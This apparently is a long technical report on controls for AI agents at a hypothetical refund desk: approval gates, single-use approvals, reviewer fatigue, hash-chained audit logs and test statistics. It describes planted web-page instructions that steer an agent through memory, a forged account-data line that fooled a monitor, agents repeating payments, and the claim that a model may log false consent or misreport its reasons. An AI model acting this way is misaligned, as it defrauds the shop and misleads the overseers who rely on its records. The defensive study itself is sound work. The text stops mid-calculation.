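The gateway in front of the payment service recomputes the digest from the call it is about to make, and refuses the call if the result differs from the approved digest. Wang (2026) explains in *Approval Laundering* that even an exact match doesn't cover side effects that other software triggers when the approved command runs.

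### Pausing and resuming a run

The customer may wait several minutes for a decision, so the software has to stop partway through a turn and continue later. With OpenAI's Agents SDK, the second refund would go as follows:

1. At 14:05 the refunds agent calls `pay_refund`. The SDK records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the pending call with the saved state of the run.
2. The application stores that state. The front agent is still waiting for the refunds agent, so the application itself tells the customer that staff are checking.
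3. At 14:12 the reviewer approves the call. The application marks it as approved and resumes the same run from the saved state, without starting a new turn.
4. The gateway rechecks the facts and makes the payment.

The last step matters because the agent resumes with the conversation as it stood at 14:05, seven minutes earlier. If the customer has since changed her mind, or a colleague has refunded her by phone, the agent can't detect it.

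| What the reviewer relied on | Check just before payment |
|---|---|
| The request is for $95 on order 6031 | The pending call has the approved digest |
| The shop has refunded $95 today | The ledger still shows $95 |
| The customer wants her money back | She hasn't withdrawn the request |
| The original charge stands | Her bank hasn't reversed it |
| The approval is valid | It hasn't expired and nobody has used it |

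If any check fails, the software should stop and prepare a new request. The refunds agent's token, which lasts only a few minutes, may also have expired during the wait. If the checks pass, the authorization server can issue another, limited to the approved refund. If nobody answers by 14:20, the request lapses and the shop doesn't pay. UT Austin's lecture warns developers never to treat a reviewer's absence as approval.

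### One approval, several payments

Suppose the reviewer instead approves a $20 goodwill refund on a $95 grinder. The payment succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The refunds agent tries again, and the authorization server issues a new single-use token because the first has been used. The ledger check allows the second refund because $75 of the price remains. The shop pays another $20 on the same approval, even though the agent used each token only once.

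In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents propose an equivalent action again when the outcome of the first is uncertain. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, and made the outcome of each action uncertain in four different ways. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them.

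| What happened after the first call | Runs in which the agent proposed it again |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24% |

These rates apply only when something has gone wrong, so they don't mean that agents repeat 40% of ordinary payments. Such failures are still common enough in busy systems to need a remedy. Progent, which decides whether a call is allowed, permitted every repeat in a related test because it doesn't count how often an agent has used an approval.

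Xu and colleagues' remedy, CapLease, keeps that count in a database outside the agent. It identifies an approval by the action and the person's confirmation, regardless of which token represents them. Each approval's record sets how many times the action may run, in this case once. If the agent asks for permission again, the server finds the existing record instead of creating a new one. Before paying, the software marks the record as "prepared" in one indivisible step, so two agents can't both claim the same approval. It then sends the payment service a key derived from the record and reuses that key for every retry, so the service doesn't pay twice.

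This stopped all 4,036 repeats from the experiment, and 12,000 deliberate crashes produced no duplicate actions. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records worked equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting count and doesn't require a special token. The count added about a millisecond per action.

The payment service has to recognise repeated keys, however. When the researchers used one that didn't, a crash between the payment and its receipt led to a second payment. The software also has to recognise the same action in different forms, such as an amount written as `20` and then as `20.00`. In a test of 324 such pairs, rules written for each tool cut the share the software missed from 13.9% to 0.9%.

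Delegation can turn one approval into several even when nothing fails, so delegated tokens need a shared counter. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that cancelling a permission after a timeout prevents a retry but doesn't show whether the original request went through. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) finds that retries, parallel calls and delegation also undermine payment protocols designed on the assumption that each authorization is used exactly once.

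### What interfaces offer and what software enforces

An approval setting is useful only if the software enforces it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. They classified how each system takes in a user's wishes, turns them into rules and enforces them. They then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex.

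Three aims recurred in the research: asking little of the user, stating the rules formally, and enforcing them with predictable code. No system achieved all three. Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which matters when someone approves an action in a hurry.

The commercial agents had larger gaps between the settings on screen and what the software did:

- The Claude chatbot has a setting called "Needs approval". With it switched on, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely.
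- Claude Cowork offered no way to withdraw access to a folder within an existing session.
- ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such permissions and opened Gmail without asking.
- Codex had a clearly labelled automatic reviewer that was off by default, but users couldn't switch it on for some tools and leave it off for others.

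All five products are closed-source, so Michael and Roesner could judge them only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since. The results still suggest a specific check for developers. If the refund desk has a setting that holds payments over $150, its developers should confirm in the gateway's code that no such payment can run without an approval record.

### Approval fatigue

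People who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

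A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session the software replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A language model acting as an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

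Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake. The automatic reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real cases in an earlier test in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure. Software that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust and stops prompting may therefore be relying on approvals from people who didn't read the prompts.

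Letting users write standing rules may reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who weren't software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

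The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review. People chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran under this design, people had approved 133 when asked. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so the study doesn't establish why the rule-writers approved more.

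Asking people for fewer, larger decisions may work better. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but people seem to read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan. At the refund desk, a reviewer could approve the outcome of a case, such as a $95 refund and its confirmation email, and the gateway could check the refund call and the email call against that decision.

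### Whether a person should always decide

MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, reported that officials at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 disagreed about whether a person must always be involved. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict what agents can do, monitor them continuously and have them report back.

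A good argument supports Phogat's position. A person can notice a kind of fraud that nobody wrote a rule for and find out things that no database contains, such as whether a grinder works. The person can also answer for the decision afterwards. An automatic reviewer reads only what the software gives it, and an attacker who finds a way past it can use the same method thousands of times.

The evidence on fatigue supports Rojas when the volume is high. If two reviewers split the refund desk's 1,200 daily requests, each would see 600, and Anthropic's testers caught very little after 50. Dedicated reviewers reading unusual cases should do better than developers interrupted during other work, but no study here measured people doing this job for a full day.

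Software can also handle the clearer cases for staff. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their interface as an automatic gate, which blocked an action if the action broke the user's instruction or if evidence was missing. With the gate, one agent ran an unsafe action in 5.0% of test cases, down from 43.3%. The shop could use such a gate to block definite violations and send staff only the cases where evidence is missing.

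If the queue still grows beyond what two people can read carefully, the shop can hire a third reviewer or raise the $150 limit. Raising it to $200 would let the refund for the second grinder go through without review, along with any false claim of the same size. The shop can use past refunds to estimate the loss from such claims and compare it with a reviewer's wages.

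## Keeping an audit record of every turn

The shop needs a reliable record of past refunds, both to estimate its losses from them and to explain a decision when somebody questions it. Suppose an auditor asks about the $40 refund on order 4417 three months after the shop paid it. By then a developer has rewritten the refund policy twice, and the refunds agent runs on a different model. The payment ledger shows the $40 payment but not the reason for it.

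An audit record should let someone outside the organization running the system establish who acted, for whom, on what input, under which permission and policy version, and with what result. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human who delegated it, verifiably within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented systems reliably meet all three requirements.

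### The record for order 4417

A full record of the refund might look like this:

```
EVENT
  records         48213 (decision) and 48214 (result)
  time            2026-11-12 14:02:07 UTC
  conversation    20418, turn 4, second tool call
  previous hash   9c41...e07b

WHO
  agent           refunds_agent, release 31
  model, prompt   hashes 5ad0...77c2 and e318...0b9f

FOR WHOM
  customer        208, from login session 7731
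  delegated by    front_agent, record 48206

ON WHAT INPUT
  call            pay_refund(order=4417, amount=40)
  consent         "yes, refund it", record 48198
  also read       ledger entry, record 48211, trusted
  outside text    none in the request

UNDER WHICH PERMISSION
  token           5502: order 4417, once, up to $40, until 14:05
  policy          refunds, version 7
  facts used      owner 208, price $40, already refunded $0
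  checks          owner, amount, consent, token: passed, by code
  staff approval  not required
  decision        allow

WITH WHAT RESULT
  payment         $40 to the original card, reference R-88120
  ledger          refunded on order 4417: $0 -> $40
```

The software should record everything up to and including the decision before it makes a payment, then add the result afterward. If the server crashes during the payment, the record will have no result, so staff will know which payment to check.

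The auditor can repeat the decision using the recorded policy version and facts. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gateway that stores the policy version and a digest of the system's state with each decision. In the paper's worked example, the same action, policy and state always give the same decision, while a stricter policy changes the decision on an email from hold to deny. For the refund, the auditor can run version 7 of the policy on a price of $40 and earlier refunds of $0, even if the current policy would decide differently. A digest can confirm that a saved copy of the state is genuine but can't recreate the state, so the refund record also contains the few values that the policy used.

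The line about staff approval matters even though this refund didn't need approval. If the line were blank, the auditor couldn't tell whether no approval was needed or the software had failed to record an approval.

### Why the agent can't write its own record

Shah and Kathrotia have ordinary code write each record to a store that the agent can't change, because entries the agent wrote itself, such as through a `write_log` tool, could be false. Planted text that leads the refunds agent to pay a stranger could also lead it to log that the customer had agreed. Even without an attack, a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the record for order 4417, the model supplied only the arguments of the call, and the software copied them as written.

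In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a system that logs the action a model proposed but not the reasoning text it generated first. They explain that this text varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Investigators lose a possible clue, but a model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action.

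### Hash chains

Even if agents can't change the log, an employee or an intruder might. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each record in the chain includes a hash, or digest, of the one before it. If *r_n* is the content of record *n* and *H* is the hash function,

*h_n* = *H*(*r_n*, *h_*{*n*−1}).

Suppose an employee changes the amount in record 48213 from $40 to $30. The record's hash changes, so it no longer matches the copy stored in record 48214. If he corrects that copy, the hash of record 48214 changes too, so he has to correct every later record in the log. If he deletes record 48213 instead, the hash stored in record 48214 no longer matches the record before it.

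Someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recompute every later hash. An organization therefore has to keep a recent hash somewhere that person can't reach. If it sends the latest hash to its auditor every night, that person can rewrite at most one day of records without detection.

Agent Flight Recorder automates this. It groups every 100 events into a Merkle tree, which combines their hashes in pairs until one remains. An auditor needs only about seven other hashes to confirm that a given event belongs to the batch. The system links each batch to the previous one and can publish the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions:

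| Change to the log | Found with a hash chain | Found with batches too | Found with published hashes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Changing the order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Substituting another version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The plain chain missed changes to the last event because no later record contained its hash. It also couldn't detect a second version of the log, since each version was internally consistent. These results follow from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

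Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. They recommend a public blockchain only for disputes between parties that haven't agreed on whom to trust, such as the shop and an outside courier whose agent it uses. *Mandato* (2026) instead proposes qualified timestamps, which certified providers issue under EU rules, but its evaluation is still only planned.

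None of this protects new records once an intruder controls the server that writes them, because the intruder can log a false consent with a valid hash.

### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain also can't expose an event that the software never recorded. If a developer's script calls the payment service directly, the payment goes through and the chain remains intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

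The shop can make payment depend on the record. In Faramesh, the software that carries out an action first requires a signed document tied to a recorded decision. Fatmi, who designed Faramesh, tried 10,000 direct calls without this document and none succeeded, but the test ran on a single computer with services built to require it. An outside payment company won't require it, which is another reason to let only the gateway hold the payment credential.

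It can also compare the log with what happened. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines a two-way test. Let *D* be the changes observed in the outside system during a run, and *S* the irreversible actions that the log marks as successful. The log passes only if *D* and *S* contain the same operations on the same targets, counting repeats. At the refund desk, software could compare the payment company's list with the log every night:

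| Payment company's list | Audit log | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| $40 on order 4417 | $40 on order 4417 | The record is correct |
| $60 on order 5120 | Nothing | A payment went around the gateway |
| Nothing | $25 on order 4980 | The payment failed, but the log says it succeeded |
| $95 on order 6013 | $95 on order 6031 | The payment went to the wrong order |

This finds a bypass only after the money has gone. It also misses actions that change nothing, such as reading a customer's account, because they leave no discrepancy. To catch those, the shop would have to compare the audit log with the database's own record of who read what.

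### What existing tools record

Many developers already collect traces, timed records of a program's steps, to find faults. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for traces, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to operations such as invoking an agent or running a tool. A trace can record the agent, its version, the model, the conversation and the number of tokens used. It leaves out messages and instructions unless developers choose to include them.

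These conventions are still changing, so a team that adopts them should expect to rename some fields later. Greptime (2026), a database vendor's history of the conventions, reports that they still had "Development" status in May. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says they now have their own repository. TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway, lists planning steps and calls through the Model Context Protocol among the operations they now cover.

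The larger problem is that these traces serve a different purpose from audit records. Shah and Kathrotia find that the traces have no standard place to record how far to trust an input or how often an agent has used an approval. Operators also commonly keep only a sample of traces to save money, and OpenTelemetry lists the fields that matter for choosing which ones to keep. A sample is enough to find a slow database, but an auditor who asks about order 4417 needs the record of that order, which the operator may have discarded.

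Each event in Agent Flight Recorder has eight parts: the proposed action, the policy's verdict, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources of the agent's information, the version of its code, and who delegated the task. To test whether this helps investigators, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in a simulated log and searched for the check that had evaluated the action. A text search of ordinary logs returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the searches, so results in real investigations will probably be less clear-cut.

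*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines the log with a check that can stop a tool call. It intercepts each call, scans the arguments for 22 suspicious patterns, applies the operator's policies, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It then adds the decision to a hash chain and signs it with the calling agent's own key. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own collection and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six of which were database queries containing a legitimate "or". *Auditable Agents* (2026) places the AEGIS log at the highest of its integrity levels, but says the results show only that such logging is practical.

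| | OpenTelemetry's agent traces | Agent Flight Recorder | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Finding faults | Settling disputes | Stopping risky calls |
| Policy decision and human approval | No standard fields | Both, with the policy version | Both |
| Exposes later changes to the log | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can stop a call | No | No | Yes |
| Covers summaries and memory | Partly | No | No |

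AEGIS would not stop or log a developer's script that calls the payment service directly, because it intercepts only calls made through the software libraries it has modified. The refund desk could use OpenTelemetry to monitor performance, but it needs a separate audit log for payments.

### Eight kinds of state transfer

Logs of tool calls leave out much of what happens between calls. Shah and Kathrotia identify eight points where software moves information between the model's prompt, the conversation history, long-term memory and the outside world. They call these state transfers and record each one.

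Every record has the same basic structure. It gives the type of transfer, the time, the session and the previous hash, followed by the agent or person responsible and the permission in force. It identifies the inputs and outputs with hashes and labels for trust and sensitivity. It also lists the checks and says whether code or a model performed each one. Different transfers then need different details:

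| Transfer | What happens | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result enters the prompt | Its source, its labels and the call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Software loads instructions, tool descriptions and memories | Hashes of each, which written rules have a control behind them, and why it admitted each memory |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, and a link to the full text |
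| Memory write | The agent stores something for later | Sources, labels, the writer, the claim's authority and the result of any verification |
| Consolidation | Software merges stored memories | Sources, authority, and which older entries it replaced or cancelled |
| Action | The agent calls a tool | Arguments, the sources behind them, the permission, and the approval with its number of uses |
| Rollback | Software returns to an earlier state | The saved copies it restored, the model server's cache, and effects already made outside |
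| Delegation | One agent gives another a task | The task, the information and permissions passed on, and the result returned |

The list includes the cache because the server that runs a model keeps partial results from text it has already processed. If the software abandons an attempt but the server keeps those results, the discarded text can still influence the next answer. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of seven families of open models in which retained results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Some commercial providers hide their cache, in which case the record can only note that its state is unknown.

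Shah and Kathrotia describe a failure that involves several transfers. An agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction. The page is long, so the software summarises the conversation, and the summary omits one of the user's constraints. The agent saves part of the page to memory, then retrieves it in a later session and takes a prohibited action. A log of tool calls shows the action but not its connection to the page. With the transfer records, an auditor can follow the hashes from the action to the memory and then to the page.

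Code can do most of the checks by comparing hashes, labels and permissions, but a model has to judge whether a reworded constraint still means the same thing. The log keeps that model's prompt and answer so that an auditor can review its judgement.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest introducing the records in stages, starting with actions and approvals, then adding the sources of information. Those two stages cover most of the refund desk's work, but an assistant on a long project needs records of summaries and memory much sooner.

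### A test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built software that writes all eight kinds of record and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless and included approved sensitive actions, summaries and clean rollbacks. The other half contained faults of six kinds, with 20 runs each:

- an injected instruction with a forged source
- a constraint that a summary dropped
- a memory that had gained more authority than its source
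- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the model server's cache in place
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or used untrusted data

They compared their records with two simpler logs:

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lifecycle traces (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
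| Transfer records, checked by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks too | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

With the standard traces, 42 of the 120 harmless runs were wrongly flagged because the traces contained no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked unauthorised. The code checks missed ten faulty runs. In all ten, a summary had lost a constraint by rewording it, but had kept every identifier that code could search for. After model checks were added, two runs remained undetected.

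The researchers also removed groups of fields to see which ones helped locate faults. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the share of faults traced to the correct step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the permissions and cache identifiers, and to 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite. A team that can't record every field should start with the links, although the fields' order of importance might change with a different mix of faults.

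The main weakness is that Shah and Kathrotia built both the faults and the software that detected them. They took the faults from the list of failures that the records were designed to expose. For example, only a log that counts the uses of an approval can readily expose its reuse, and the two simpler logs didn't have that count. The 98.3% therefore shows that the fields are sufficient for anticipated faults, but it is much weaker evidence about other faults. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the method still needs testing with live models in real businesses.

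The absence of false alarms in the 120 runs also offers only limited reassurance. A true rate of 1% could easily produce that result, and it would mean about 100 false alarms a day at the refund desk.

### Storage and delay

Suppose the refund desk writes five records in each turn: one when the software assembles the prompt, two for the tool calls, and two for their results. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, so the desk writes

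60,000 × 5 × 524 bytes ≈ 157 MB

a day, or about 57 GB a year. A laptop could hold several years of this. The full text of messages and tool results is extra. If each of the day's 300,000 pieces of text averaged 2 kB, they would add 600 MB a day. Agents that work through a screen need far more space, because a thousand archived screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

The delay is also small. Across 20,000 records, seven of the eight transfers each took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds. Compaction, the eighth, took 81.6 microseconds because the software had to compare the text before and after. Five records would therefore add about a tenth of a millisecond to an ordinary turn at the refund desk.

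Agent Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing one hash for every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about $7 a day for the refund desk. Publishing the same hashes on the main Ethereum network would cost over $20,000 a day. These estimates assume fixed fees, but actual fees vary a great deal.

AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, mostly because it also sends each call to a separate service and scans it. That is still short compared with the model's own response time, which Yuan and colleagues put at 1 to 30 seconds. Checks that need another model take much longer than writing the record, so the shop should use them only for summaries and memory.

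### When the log contains no approvals

Missing fields can also make a good rule useless. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) took runs that AgentDojo's creators had recorded and replayed them through a monitor, without running any agent. The monitor applied five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data outside.

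The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. None of the recorded runs contained an approval, so the monitor flagged every action it recognised as risky. The logs also had no timestamps, so it was impossible to test a rule such as "the customer must have agreed within the past 24 hours". If the refund desk's log omitted consent, a rule requiring it would flag all 10,000 legitimate refunds a day.

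Adding a field for approvals would not have fixed these logs, because in AgentDojo the user writes one message and the agent then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark used to test LEANGUARD, agents must ask before making changes. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. A shop that wants its log to prove consent therefore has to include a step where the customer gives consent.

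The researchers also tried a rule that used more of the history, flagging a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the user's account data. This cut the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but also lowered attack detection from 79% to 70%. However, the rule accepted any text formatted like account data. When the researchers planted a line in that format naming the attacker, 94% of the previously flagged transfers passed.

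They fixed this by accepting a recipient only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, the planted line never worked, and the other rates didn't change. Without an attacker, the two versions of the rule gave identical results, so an ordinary test would not have shown which was safe. This is a strong reason to record which call produced each result, as Shah and Kathrotia's observation records do.

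Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum of twelve fields for an audit record: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and level of trust. The record for order 4417 covers all of them.

### Privacy and retention

A detailed log is also a new collection of personal data. *AgentLeak* counted logs among the channels through which agents leak private information. The refund desk should therefore store customers' words and addresses in a separate encrypted database rather than in the hash chain. The record for order 4417 would then contain a hash and a pointer to the database in place of "yes, refund it".

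A hash doesn't always hide the original value. Anyone can hash every customer number from 1 to 1,000,000 and find the one that matches. For such identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can reproduce without the secret key.

Auditors rarely need the whole log. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But it derives these keys from a batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for instance through a court order, can read every event in the batch.

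Customers may also ask the shop to delete their data, but removing a record would break the chain. The shop can instead delete the stored content, or destroy the key that decrypts it, and leave the hash in place. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that destroying an event's own key isn't enough, because the software can derive it again from the batch key, which in their design is itself derived from a master secret. A shop that expects deletion requests would do better to generate a separate random key for each customer. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals.

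The shop also has to decide how long to keep everything. It might keep the compact records for several years, in case of a dispute, and delete the full text after a few months. Shah and Kathrotia add that if a conversation has contributed to an agent's long-term memory, the shop should keep the relevant messages for as long as the memory exists, so that people can check where it came from.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

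Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article doesn't require a blockchain or any other cryptographic protection against tampering.

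Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months of the refund desk's compact records would take up about 29 GB.

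These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

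The refund desk is probably not a high-risk system, because deciding refunds on ordinary purchases isn't one of the listed uses. That could change if the shop let the same agents decide which customers may buy on credit. The shop would then need logging in place by December 2027.

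## Testing the controls before and after release

The refund desk now has narrow tokens, a refund policy, checks on messages, a queue for staff and an audit log. Before the shop relies on these controls for real refunds, its managers need evidence for five claims. Each claim needs its own test, because a system can pass one test and fail another.

| Claim | Test | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
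| Every tool call passes a check | Call the payment service by every route that avoids the gateway, and switch off the policy software during a call | All the direct calls fail, and so does the call that the software couldn't check |
| The rules are narrow enough | Present the policy with calls that a task doesn't need | The policy denies them, especially those that move money |
| Attacks rarely succeed | Have people who know the design attack it | Very few successes in many different attempts |
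| Legitimate work continues | Run ordinary refund conversations through the checks | Few false denials, and as many completed cases as before |
| The records are complete | Compare the log with the payment company's list, and ask an outsider to explain some refunds from the log alone | No unmatched payments, and correct explanations |

### Seven requirements and a checklist

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorising what agents do. They rated three set-ups against these requirements: an MCP server protected by OAuth within one company, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, and a hypothetical workflow between the agents of two companies. They based the ratings on documentation, and none of the three is an audited production system.

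| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every call to a verified chain of principals | Partial | Substantial | None |
| State explicitly what authority each agent receives | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrow authority at each delegation | None | None | None |
| Limit what an agent can learn by combining permitted calls | None | None | None |
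| End authority when the task ends or the user withdraws it | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Check each call with software independent of the model | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Keep records that resist tampering and lead back to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |

The limit on combined calls is the least met of the seven. None of the ten kinds of mechanism that Surapani and colleagues reviewed covered it more than partially. They also find that few systems combine independent checks with records that identify the responsible person, since most treat these as separate jobs.

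Not every system needs all seven at once. For a single agent with a fixed set of tools in one organisation, Surapani and colleagues would start with identity, independent checks and audit. The refund desk delegates between four agents, so it also needs explicit authority that narrows with each delegation.

The requirements translate into eight questions to answer before release. Each answer should be a policy, a log extract or a test result, because an assurance from the developers isn't evidence.

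1. Can the system trace every consequential call to a named person without anyone reconstructing the chain by hand?
2. Can a reviewer read what authority a sub-agent has, and is it narrower than its parent's?
3. After an agent reads untrusted text, does a payment or message have to pass a check that reading alone would not satisfy?
4. Does cancelling a task stop calls that are already pending?
5. Does any permission depend on the model being truthful about its intent?
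6. Can a non-expert understand what an approval allows?
7. Can a user contest a completed action, and does the record contain enough to settle the matter?
8. Could two permitted tools together disclose more than the task needs, and does anything prevent it?

According to Surapani and colleagues, most deployments don't yet have a good answer to questions about the model's truthfulness or about combinations of tools. The refund desk relies on the model's truthfulness if a model reads the customer's message and records that she consented. A confirmation button would remove that weakness.

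Task cancellation is easy to test badly. In one proposed scenario, a user authorises an hour of database queries and withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Queries before minute 45 must succeed, and a query at minute 50 must fail. The test also covers a query in progress when permission is withdrawn and an agent that has kept a copy of its credentials. For the refund desk, the equivalent is the customer who changes her mind while her refund token is still valid.

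### Five measures

Each of these measures can look good in a system that doesn't work.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal | It is zero if the software denies everything |
| False denial rate | Share of legitimate actions that the controls block | It is zero if the software allows everything |
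| Utility | Share of legitimate tasks the system completes | It can stay high while the rules leave dangerous actions open |
| Delay | Time the checks add, both typically and in the slowest 1% of cases | It is short if checks time out and let calls through |
| Reviewer load | Requests held per day, multiplied by the time each takes | It is light if reviewers approve without reading |

In Sankar and colleagues' read-only test of LEANGUARD, successful direct attacks fell by 52 percentage points, but completed legitimate work also fell by 41. Attack reduction therefore needs to be reported alongside the false denial rate, which measures how often controls block legitimate requests. Surapani and colleagues say studies almost always omit this rate. They recommend measuring security and usefulness on the same realistic workflows, because rules that serve neither goal well could still score well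 on both if each were measured on different tasks.

### What a clean test result allows

Suppose testers attack the refund desk 300 times and never succeed. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

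For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. The table shows what such bounds mean if the desk faces ten attacks a day.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Successful attacks the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About one a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | One every ten days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 100 days |
| 11,000 | 0.03% | One a year |

A single success in 300 attempts would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

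The 1% bound assumes that the 300 attempts are independent. If they consist of 30 ideas, each worded in ten ways, and all ten wordings of an idea tend to fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent attempts would, and the bound is nearer 9.5% than 1%. Real attackers are not independent of one another either. Someone who finds a way to get a refund on a stranger's order will soon use it again and may tell other people, so "one every ten days" is a better estimate of the wait for the first success than of the losses that follow.

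False denials are easier to measure because legitimate calls are plentiful. A rate of 0.5% sounds small, but it blocks 600 of the desk's 120,000 daily calls. Each conversation has 12 calls, so if the denials fall at random, the share of conversations with at least one is

1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 5.8%,

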